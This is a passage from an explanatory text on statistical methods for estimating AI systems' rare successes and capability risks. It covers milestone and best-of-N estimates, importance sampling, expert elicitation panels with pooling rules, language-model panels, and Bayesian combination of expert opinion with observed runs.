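Some tasks have no natural stages, or contain a stage that the system never passes. For these, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N. Each time the system has to act, it produces *N* possible continuations, known as completions. The evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gives them, and an expert chooses the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert chooses the completion at position *i*, the estimated success rate is multiplied by

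1/(*i*(*i* + 1)).

Choosing the first completion therefore multiplies the estimate by 1/2, choosing the second by 1/6, and choosing the third by 1/12. If an expert chooses completions 1, 3, 1 and 2 in a four-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6, or about 0.35%.

The formula comes from information theory. The factors 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so they can serve as a probability distribution over positions. Under that distribution, naming position *i* takes log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits, and Phuong and colleagues measured the expert's contribution by the total number of bits.

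But the formula counts help even when the system needed none. If a task has five steps and the first completion always works at each, the true success rate is close to 100%, but the estimate is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. A different conversion from bits to probability wouldn't solve this. As Højmark and colleagues point out, an evaluator could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", until it needed as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks would still have very different success rates, so no formula could recover both rates from the number of bits.

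Later work on expert help mostly leaves out the conversion. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes first running a system without a user, then recording how much user involvement it needs to complete the task. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of work in professional software, counts human interventions and the seconds people spend operating the program. On one level of tasks in a code editor, Qwen2.5-VL's success rate rose from 6.7% to 66.7% when a person could take over. When the system had to ask for help instead, it gained little because it rarely asked. Figures like these are useful to a company that will have staff available to help, but they don't give the success rate without help.

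### The test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks, each with two to eight stages, using the OpenAI models GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. They describe the tasks as mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, although they label only four of the ten as adapted from it. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each stage, starting later stages from the model's own successful attempts at earlier ones. For expert best-of-N, they made three guided runs per task, with 16 completions at every step.

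They graded the full runs in two ways. Strict grading required the model to submit the right answer at every stage, in order. The other method counted only the final answer. The table gives results for five of the tasks and the average for all ten.

| Task | Full runs, final answer only | Full runs, every stage enforced | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
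| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 38% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Hunt through files for clues | 79% | 46% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate freon volumes | 91% | 58% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58% | 46% | 44% | 3% |

The milestone method did well under strict grading, where only one of the ten true rates fell outside its interval. When only the final answer counted, seven were above their intervals. Two of these were above by less than two percentage points, which could be chance, since the true rates come from 100 runs and have standard errors of around four points. But the gaps for the file hunt and the freon calculation are far too large to be chance. The two gradings used the same runs, so the difference between 58% and 46% comes entirely from runs that reached the right answer without the planned sequence of submissions.

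Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates correlated only weakly with the true rates (about 0.2 across the ten tasks). The doubling task shows the flaw in the formula. The model completed this task 96% of the time, but the reported estimate was 0.4%. That matches the 1/256 the formula gives when the expert chooses the first completion at all eight stages.

However, the methods are meant for tasks where success is rare, and only one of the ten tasks had a true success rate below 25%. On that task, the milestone estimate was 30 times too low. One task isn't enough to judge how well the methods work when success is rare, and measuring the true success rate on such tasks takes the many full runs that the methods are supposed to avoid.

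### Letting experts choose where to test

Expert best-of-N resembles importance sampling, an established method for estimating rare events, but with the wrong correction. In importance sampling, the evaluator deliberately tests more often where success seems likely, and then gives each success less weight to make up for it. If a condition *x* occurs with probability *p*(*x*) in the situation of interest and with probability *q*(*x*) in the tests, each result under that condition gets the weight

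*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the successes divided by the number of runs. On average it equals the true rate, because multiplying by *p*/*q* cancels the change in how often each condition appears.

Suppose 5% of company networks have an outdated server. An AI system can break into 40% of these networks and 1% of the others, so its overall success rate is 2.95%. An evaluator who doesn't know the system's success rates asks a security expert, who suspects that the server matters. The evaluator makes ten runs on networks with the server and ten on networks without it, then weights each success by that type's share of all networks divided by its share of the runs. A success with the server gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and a success without it gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If the system succeeds four times with the server and never without it, the estimated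 overall success rate is (4 × 0.1)/20, or 2%. Twenty runs on randomly chosen networks would have had a 55% chance of producing no successes.

If the expert was wrong about the server, the weights would still give the right answer on average, and the evaluator would only have wasted some runs. The method appeals to people who distrust expert estimates because the expert's opinion affects where the evaluator looks but not what the estimate converges to.

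The same reasoning gives the weight that expert best-of-N should have used. Suppose a share *s* of the system's completions at a step are useful, and the expert always picks one of those at random. Each useful completion is then 1/*s* times as likely as it would be without the expert, so the correct weight is *s*. When almost every completion is useful, the weight should be close to 1, not 1/2. This share can't be inferred from the position of the chosen completion, and the formula's estimate can also be far too high. If only one completion in 16 is useful but it comes first at each of five steps, expert best-of-N still gives 1/32, when the true rate is about one in a million.

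In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) replaced the human expert with a learned predictor. They estimated how often rare failures occur, but the same mathematics applies to rare successes. One of their systems kept a simulated humanoid body standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. These falls were too rare for the predictor to learn which starting positions were risky, so the researchers trained it on earlier versions of the system, which fell more often.

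The method draws starting positions at random from a distribution *p* and keeps each position *x* with probability √*f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the predicted probability of failure from *x*. It runs the system only from the positions it keeps, and weights each failure in proportion to 1/√*f*(*x*). It uses the square root because the same position can lead to a failure in one run and not in the next. If *q* is the distribution of the kept positions, the part of the variance that depends on *q* is the sum of *p*(*x*)²*f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all positions, which is smallest when *q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*)√*f*(*x*). A predictor that is too high everywhere by the same factor doesn't make the estimate worse, because the factor cancels.

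Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 runs of the humanoid to estimate its failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 using random testing. For a simulated car, they needed 750 runs compared with 11,000. These savings depend on the weaker versions failing in similar ways to the final one. An evaluator looking for rare successes would need to learn from a system that succeeds more often, perhaps the same model with hints or, if one is available, a stronger model.

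### What the weights require

The tests must have some chance of sampling every condition under which the system can succeed. If *q*(*x*) is zero for any of those conditions, weighting cannot recover the missed successes, and the estimate is too low in the same way as the milestone estimate.

The tests also need to reach a condition more than very occasionally. In the network example, one success without the outdated server would add 9.5 percentage points to the estimate. About 90% of the time, ten runs include no such success, and the estimate tends to be somewhat low. The rest of the time it is much too high. These errors average out over many estimates, but an evaluator makes only one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a severe version of this problem, in which the estimate can collapse because the tests produce more of the rare events but miss the places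 where most of them would normally occur.

Finally, the evaluator must know *p* and *q*, at least up to a constant factor. An evaluator can realistically know them for starting positions in a simulator. It is harder to know what share of company networks have a particular weakness, or how likely a human expert was to make a particular choice.

With language models, evaluators can sometimes calculate the weights from the probabilities the model gives to each fragment of text. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make it produce a rare kind of answer more often, then used the weights to recover the original model's rate. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires the probability of each answer under both models, which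 a developer's ordinary interface often doesn't provide.

Long runs make this much harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all its fragments. If the two models' probabilities differed by 1% in the same direction at each of 10,000 fragments, the weight would differ from 1 by a factor of about 10⁴³. One technique that Angell and colleagues use reduces this problem by having the altered model write only the opening of an answer and the original model write the rest, so that only the opening affects the weight. An expert's hint at the start of a long task might work similarly, if someone could say how likely the system was to produce the hint's idea unaided.

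### Stages that every success must pass

The milestone method resembles subset simulation, an established method that engineers use to estimate the chance that a structure fails. Both methods multiply conditional probabilities, but subset simulation defines its stages by a score. Stage 1 might be any outcome that scores above 50, stage 2 any above 70, and success any above 90. An outcome above 90 is also above 70 and 50, however it was reached, so the stages can't exclude a valid route.

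According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around ten million ordinary samples. Subset simulation can split it into five stages with a probability of one in ten each, and needs only about 100,000 samples. However, someone has to find a score that rises as the system approaches success. Uesato and colleagues rejected subset simulation because their systems only passed or failed. For some software tasks, the score might be the number of tests a program passes, but a system can be one insight away from solving a mathematical problem without showing any measurable progress.

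Højmark and colleagues suggested another method, weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since adapted to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The method starts many answers at once and gives them equal weights that add up to 1. At regular checkpoints, it sorts the unfinished answers into groups by how promising they look. It copies answers in groups that have few and drops some in groups that have many, then divides each group's total weight among its remaining answers. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that succeed. Unpromising answers keep their share of the weight, so success by an unexpected route still counts toward the estimate, which is correct on average however the evaluator forms the groups.

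The method is very inefficient when the groups are poor, though. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model would produce a toxic story from one prompt, which happened about once in 80,000 attempts. Compared with plain sampling, they needed less than half as many samples with the best grouping, but more than twice as many when they grouped unfinished stories only by how toxic they already were. With random groups, 91% of their estimates were zero. Long tasks with tools would add another difficulty, because evaluators would have to copy the state of every computer the system was using at each checkpoint.

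Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use results from the whole test to estimate success on hard problems, without dividing tasks into stages. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, they assume that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0% and 100%. They fit the curve to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, then calculate how many problems the system would solve at least once in *k* attempts. They also give extra attempts to the problems that look hardest. Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to results from 10,000 attempts per problem. But for large *k*, the prediction depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve near zero, where a small number of attempts provides the least data. The method also assumes that the system doesn't learn from failed attempts.

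None of these studies estimated rare successes on week-long tasks like the one in the four-run example. For such tasks, the most practical use of stages may be to try out better tools on one part of the task. Suppose the model completed the first third of the work in all four runs, and the experts think it usually failed in the second third because the weak harness cut off its test results. The evaluator could fix that one fault and restart the model from the end of the first third ten times, then do the same for the final third. Seven successes in ten and eight in ten would give an estimate of 1 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. This would be close to the panel's 60%, and would be based mostly on runs with the better tools. It would still omit any route that skips a stage, and the 100% for the first third would be based on only four runs.

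## The case for expert inference from indirect evidence

Restarting a model partway through a task still requires some runs with the better tools, and sometimes no feasible run comes close to the situation that matters, such as an attack on a real company. A developer planning for next year's model has nothing to run yet. Supporters of expert inference think experts in the field should then use what evaluators have measured to estimate what they haven't. In the four-run example, supporters would report the panel's 60%.

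The main argument for expert inference is that somebody has to make this inference anyway. An evaluator who reports 25% for the weak harness leaves readers to guess how much good tools would add, and most readers know less about that than the panel does. The experts can also use information that a count of successes leaves out. They can read the records of the four runs to see whether the model misunderstood the problem or merely lost its test results, and they may know how much similar models gained from the same change of tools.

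Other industries have long relied on expert inference when they could not observe what they needed to know. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear power plants. Supporters accept that experts are often overconfident and misread questions, so they want a fixed procedure instead of a quick opinion.

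### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI's studies use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see an anonymous summary of the group's answers after each round.

In the investigation step, every expert studies the same material and writes down an estimate, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's, so that the first person to speak doesn't influence everybody. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains that, for each quantity, SaferAI asks experts for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value. This format is supposed to reduce overconfidence by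 making experts consider both extremes before they choose a best guess.

The stated confidence also makes different experts' ranges comparable. Suppose a panel member in the four-run example gives a range of 40% to 85%, a best guess of 60%, and 70% confidence in the range. A simple way to convert this to a 90% confidence range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, which gives about 34% to 92%.

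Then the experts discuss their answers, with a facilitator directing them to the largest disagreements. They don't have to reach consensus. They use the discussion to share evidence, test arguments, and find out whether everyone understood the question in the same way. In the four-run example, they might discover that one expert counted web search as part of "good tools" and another didn't.

Each expert then gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula. Nobody has to negotiate a common number, so any remaining disagreement is visible in the individual answers.

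### A pilot study with five benchmark tasks

Murray and colleagues tried a short version of this protocol in a two-hour online workshop. They invited 20 experts in cybersecurity and AI, and 11 accepted. Two of them couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question, which left five people's answers for the three hardest tasks.

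The experts estimated the probability that a cybercrime group would succeed in creating malware with a language model's help, which is a success rate for people using a model, not for the model alone. Their evidence came from Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from security competitions. Each puzzle has a first-solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles with first-solve times from 7 to 330 minutes. For each one, the experts had to assume it was the hardest puzzle the model could solve.

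The experts also received a starting figure of 25% for a group without a language model, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. They worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle: seven and a half to read and make an estimate, five for discussion, and two and a half to revise. These are the averages of their final answers:

| First-solve time of the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B | All experts |
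|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 raised the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The estimate for the whole benchmark goes slightly beyond what they asked, because four Cybench puzzles have longer first-solve times than the hardest one in the study, and one of those times is 24 hours.

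Models have improved quickly on Cybench. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the puzzles in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude 4.5 solved about 60% later that year. The strongest models of 2026 probably solve well over 60%, since Claude Mythos Preview can complete The Last Ones. So the experts' answers for the hardest puzzles are probably the relevant ones now.

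Unfortunately, they also disagreed most on those answers. For the easiest puzzle, all the final estimates were between 25.5% and 30%. For the hardest, Group B's two estimates were both 38%, while Group A's three were 70%, 70% and 75%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that competition puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real operations involve many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a model well.

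Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but not between the groups. On the 244-minute puzzle, Group A's estimates went from 40%, 55% and 60% to 55%, 60% and 60%, while Group B's went from 32% and 35% to 33% and 33%. The gap between the two averages grew from 18 to 25 points. The five final answers therefore aren't independent evidence. For the hardest puzzle, the standard error of the average is about 8 points if the five experts are treated as independent, but 17 if only the two group averages are. Treating the experts as independent is the same mistake as treating repeated runs on one task as runs on different tasks.

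Murray and colleagues asked experts about five first-solve times, then used Bayesian interpolation to fit a curve that estimates the probability for times in between. A computer draws many possible curves, favouring those that fit the experts' answers, and the spread of the curves shows the uncertainty. The curves have to pass close to the experts' average where the experts agree, but that average has less influence where they disagree, because a wide range of curves fits. The standard deviation of the final answers was 1.7 points for the easiest puzzle and 18.6 for the hardest. Murray and colleagues offer the curve to illustrate the trend, not to give precise estimates. It can't reveal an error that all the experts share, because their agreement would make the curve look more certain.

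The study's design may have inflated the estimates. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their answer each time. The experts also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a puzzle once or reliably, and in one attempt or several. Better instructions could fix these problems, but the groups would still disagree about how much competition puzzles reveal about real operations. Murray and colleagues think more puzzles of this kind wouldn't resolve that disagreement, and recommend tests closer to real use, such as experiments that compare people working with and without a model.

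For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a larger panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity answered similar conditional questions. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. No evaluation could measure such a risk directly, so supporters can fairly ask what could replace expert judgement. But events won't soon show whether the estimates are right either, because the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one.

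### Four ways to pool the answers

The formula used in the last step of the protocol can change the result a great deal, as with the five answers for the hardest Cybench puzzle (38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%).

The mean, 58%, is the natural choice for someone who thinks one of the experts is right but has no idea which, since the probability of success is then the average of the experts' estimates. However, the mean depends on how many people from each side happened to attend.

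The median is 70%. One extreme answer can't move the median far, which is why SaferAI uses it to summarise first-round estimates. It works badly when a panel splits into two camps, because it then falls roughly where the larger camp's answers are. One more expert answering 38% would have lowered the median from 70% to 54%, but the mean only from 58% to 55%.

Averaging log-odds gives 59%. The log-odds of a probability *p* are

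*L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The five answers have log-odds of −0.49, −0.49, 0.85, 0.85 and 1.10. Their average is 0.36, which converts back to 59% using *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)). This is close to the mean of the five answers because none of them is near 0% or 100%. For rare events, the two methods can differ widely. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 10%, the mean is about 5% but the log-odds average converts to about 1%.

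Supporters of pooling log-odds like how it handles new evidence. Suppose the experts learn something that is four times as likely if the group would succeed as if it would fail. Each expert's log-odds should rise by ln 4, and the pooled log-odds rise by the same amount whether the experts update before or after pooling. The mean of probabilities doesn't have this property. But with log-odds, a single expert who answers 0% forces the pooled result to 0%.

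All three rules treat the experts as equally reliable. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, middle and high value, which should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true answer. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

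With *N* questions, observed shares *s*₁ to *s*₄ and expected shares *p*₁ to *p*₄, the mismatch is

*D* = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + … + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)],

where a share of zero contributes nothing. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as *D*. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would look at least this bad. The organisers multiply it by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and usually ignore experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

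Suppose that, on ten test questions, one expert has 1, 4, 5 and 0 true answers in the four intervals. Their *D* is 1.5 and their calibration score is 0.68. An overconfident expert with counts of 3, 2, 3 and 2 has a *D* of 10.6 and a score of 0.014, so they get about a fiftieth of the first expert's weight.

Murray and colleagues didn't ask test questions, so nobody knows which of their experts would have scored well. But if the members of one group had scored 0.68 and those of the other 0.014, with equal information scores, a weighted mean of their best guesses would depend almost entirely on which group did better:

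| Pooling rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 58% |
| Median | 70% |
| Average of log-odds | 59% |
| Cooke's weights, if Group A did better on the test questions | 71% |
| Cooke's weights, if Group B did better on the test questions | 39% |

Performance weights don't always matter this much. In a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, equal weights gave a similar median for 2050 under high warming. Performance weights are most useful when experts disagree as sharply as these five did, provided that the test questions require the same kind of judgement as the real question. Such test questions are hard to find for AI. Organisers could ask experts to predict benchmark scores they haven't seen, but someone who is good at that may still be a poor judge of what criminals can do with a model.

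No formula can resolve the disagreement between Groups A and B. The mean of 58% is 12 points from the nearest expert's estimate, and a reader who saw only the mean would not know that the panel had split. An evaluator who pools estimates like these should also publish the individual ones.

### Combining many small estimates

The workshop covered only one step of an attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a larger method, which SaferAI published in December 2025. They choose a set of scenarios, break each into separate quantities, and estimate those quantities for a world without AI assistance. They then choose a benchmark for each quantity and ask experts to estimate how the quantity would change as models solve harder tasks on that benchmark. Finally, they combine the results in a simulation.

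*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The nine experts who took part worked on only one of these, making two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about counts, such as the number of attempts in a year, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder.

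The method fixes some of the problems in the pilot study. A model "can solve" a task only if it succeeds more than nine times in ten, so experts no longer have to guess whether one success is enough. Experts give ranges as well as best guesses, and they work in their own time instead of in a two-hour workshop. But one scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

When an attack requires several steps, the simulation multiplies their probabilities, just as the milestone method does with stages. The result depends on whether the experts' estimates are averaged before or after multiplying. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps an 80% chance of success and another gives each 40%. If the evaluator averages the experts at each step and then multiplies, the result is 0.6³, or about 22%. If the evaluator multiplies each expert's own estimates first, the results are 51% and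 6%, which average 29%. The simulation draws all the values in a given scenario from one expert, which preserves the tendency for an expert who is optimistic about one step to be optimistic about the others.

Each step of a problem is easier to estimate than the whole problem, and estimating the steps separately shows which one contributes most to the uncertainty. However, the list of steps may leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate. Experts may also imagine different versions of the same step, in which case the combined figure may not describe any coherent scenario.

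In a small experiment, SaferAI tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. It gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probability estimates, three of which it had falsified, and warned him that some might be false. It had raised one from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, and lowered the third from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three and suggested about 60% in place of the 85%. But he called both raised figures only "a little high", which suggests that a reviewer can tell the direction of an error better than its size. The experiment involved only one reviewer, who knew to look for mistakes. For now, SaferAI itself advises against basing decisions on the exact results of its models.

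### Language models in place of experts

Human panels are too slow and expensive to estimate every quantity in nine scenarios. SaferAI therefore also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts, each with a detailed professional background. For each estimate, the model first analyses what solving the benchmark task implies about a system's abilities. It then sets a plausible range, criticises its own reasoning and gives a final number. The prompt includes a statement that the model has been overconfident in the past. SaferAI averages the five answers, and a human expert checks the results for implausible values.

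In the scenario that human experts also estimated, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often lower counts. They also expressed less uncertainty than the human experts, especially about more capable models. This could be a serious flaw if evaluators use the uncertainty ranges to decide how cautious to be.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the Cybench workshop with simulated panels. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, whereas the two human groups differed by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were higher and differed from Group A's by 12.8 points on average. These results don't show that Group A was right, because the models may have learned from the same kind of writing that shaped Group A's opinions, and nobody has measured the true probability.

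Simulated panels can also estimate benchmark scores that evaluators have already measured. Lorenz and Fritz took published scores for AI agents (models with their harnesses) on three cybersecurity benchmarks and hid one score at a time. They gave the panel the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the missing score. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Guessing the average of the remaining scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

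The panels relied heavily on knowing which agents they were judging. On Cybench, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.97 with full information and −0.22 when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark. The negative correlation is unsurprising because hiding a strong agent's score lowers the average of the scores the panel can see, so a panel that guesses near that average will guess slightly lower for strong agents than for weak ones.

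This test is easier than the problem in the four-run example, because the panel could see how other agents had done on the same benchmark under the published conditions. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent whose results the panel could see. Evaluators face the same situation whenever they test a new model stronger than all previous ones.

Having one model play more experts adds little independent opinion. In Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of SaferAI's nine-expert study, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average at first, and by only 0.5 after they saw a summary of one another's arguments. The same character played by different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after. Five characters played by one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and disagreement between models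 is a better sign of uncertainty than disagreement between characters.

The strongest argument for simulated panels may be that evaluators can easily question them again. In the same rerun, both panels gave surprisingly low figures for the size of ransom payments. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had started from the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing, when the question was about victims who paid. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, and most of the gap with the human experts disappeared. Reconvening a human panel to correct one ambiguous question would rarely be practical.

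Language models can also estimate a single missing input to a capability figure. WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. Its creator wanted to calculate time horizons like METR's but couldn't afford to time people on the tasks, so he asked four language models how long a typical AI researcher, working without AI help, would need to reach each of five scores on every task. He combined these estimates with the results of real runs by ten AI models. The resulting time horizons rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every 4.8 months.

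The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's creator had estimated times for three tasks before looking at the models' estimates. His were about three times shorter for the lowest score and eight times shorter for the highest. Adjusting all the times to match his estimates made the time horizons three to eight times shorter but changed the doubling time only to 5.7 months.

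The growth rate is less sensitive because if every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. It changed here because the gap between his estimates and the models' grew with the difficulty of the target score. Estimated human times may therefore be accurate enough to follow a trend even when they are too inaccurate to establish how long a task a model can complete today. His own estimates may also be wrong, since nobody has timed a person on these tasks.

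## The case for combining both in one explicit calculation

An evaluator who reports only the runs or only the panel's 60% gives the other no weight, and few people think either should be ignored. In practice, an evaluator might consider both the one success in four runs and the panel's 60%, then settle on something like 45%. Readers can't see how that evaluator weighed the two, or work out what estimate other weights would have produced. Supporters of an explicit calculation want evaluators to write the weights down so that others can change them.

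Murray and colleagues also expect mistakes to be easier to find in an explicit calculation. They give the example of a risk model that predicts ten times as much damage as before. If the damage doesn't rise, someone can check the inputs for the faulty one, which is much harder after a warning of "significant" harm.

### Treating an opinion as a number of runs

The simplest version uses the Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain success rate by a count of successes, *a*, and a count of failures, *b*. The plausibility of a success rate *p* is then proportional to

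*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1),

and the mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). To update the distribution, the evaluator adds new successes to *a* and new failures to *b*. This works because the probability of seeing *s* successes and *f* failures is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^*f*, so multiplying the two expressions just adds the exponents.

An evaluator can combine expert opinion with observed runs by counting the opinion as additional runs. Suppose the evaluator decides that the panel's 60% estimate is as informative as ten runs, and counts it as six successes and four failures. Adding the one observed success and three observed failures gives seven of each, so the combined estimate is 50%, with a 95% interval from 25% to 75%. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this figure of ten the prior effective sample size (Ji, 2026, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and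 Biologic Clinical Trials*).

The evaluator has to justify counting the panel's opinion as ten runs. One way is to compare that number with the experts' own ranges. The panel member whose range converted to 34% to 92% at 90% confidence was about as uncertain as someone who had seen seven runs. Ten may be fair for a whole panel, or too high if its members are overconfident. It also gives the opinion 10/14 of the total weight, which may surprise readers who assumed that real runs would count for more.

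Anyone who disagrees can multiply either pair of counts by a fraction. If *w* is the weight on the panel and *v* the weight on the runs, the combined mean is

(6*w* + *v*)/(10*w* + 4*v*).

| Weight on the panel | Weight on the runs | Successes | Failures | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 30% to 86% |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 1/5 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 37% | 7% to 75% |
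| 1 | 1/2 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 54% | 27% to 80% |
| 1/5 | 1/2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 43% | 6% to 86% |

The mean depends only on the ratio of the two weights, while the width of the interval depends mostly on how much evidence remains after weighting. An evaluator who distrusts both sources gets a moderate-looking mean of 43%, but the interval is so wide that it excludes almost nothing.

### Discounting and shifting

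Giving the runs less weight is the wrong way to correct for a weak harness, because the direction of the error is known. In the earlier case of 100 successes in 400 runs with the weak harness, halving the weight leaves 50 successes and 150 failures. Adding the panel's six successes and four failures gives an estimate of 27%, with an interval from 21% to 33%. The estimate still depends almost entirely on the 25% success rate in the weak harness.

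An evaluator who knows how much the harness lowered the model's success rate should raise the estimate to correct for it. The usual scale for this correction is log-odds, because shifting the log-odds can't push a probability below 0% or above 100%. A success rate of 25% has log-odds of −1.10. If good tools would add 1, the corrected log-odds are −0.10, or a success rate of about 48%.

Nobody knows such a shift exactly, and the uncertainty about it has to enter the calculation too. If the errors are independent, their variances add. The variance of observed log-odds is roughly 1/*s* + 1/*f*, where *s* and *f* are the numbers of successes and failures, so it is 1.33 for one success and three failures. If the shift is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total variance is 1.33 + 0.25, or 1.58. The formula is crude for four runs, but it shows what happens as the runs accumulate. Every interval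 in the following table is centred on the same 48% on the log-odds scale:

| Standard deviation of the shift | 1 success in 4 runs | 100 successes in 400 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% to 90% | 42% to 53% |
| 0.5 | 7% to 91% | 25% to 71% |
| 1 | 4% to 95% | 11% to 87% |

With four runs, doubt about the harness hardly matters because chance error is so much larger. By 400 runs, that doubt accounts for nearly all the uncertainty, and more runs in the weak harness can't reduce it. Discounting every run by a fixed fraction ignores this limit, so the interval keeps shrinking around the wrong value as runs accumulate. At half weight, for example, 800 runs still count as 400.

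Discounting the runs can be understood as allowing for a shift of unknown direction in their results. Halving the weight of the four runs doubles their variance from 1.33 to 2.67, as would adding a shift that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1.15. Discounting would be reasonable if the harness were as likely to help the model as to hinder it, but the evaluator in the example has good reason to think it hinders.

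The evaluator can combine the shifted runs with the panel by weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. The panel's six and four give log-odds of 0.41 with a variance of 0.42. Combining these with the shifted runs, which have a variance of 1.58, gives an estimate of 57%, with an interval from 30% to 81%. This is valid only if the shift came from a source other than the panel, because otherwise the calculation counts the experts' opinion about good tools twice.

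### How medical researchers adjust for bias

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades because they often have to advise on treatments using studies of the wrong patients or the wrong dose. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) sets out a method in which experts estimate how much such mismatches shift each study's result.

Their example was an injection meant to stop pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the eight comparative studies they had was randomised, and the doses, patients and outcomes often differed from those that mattered in Britain.

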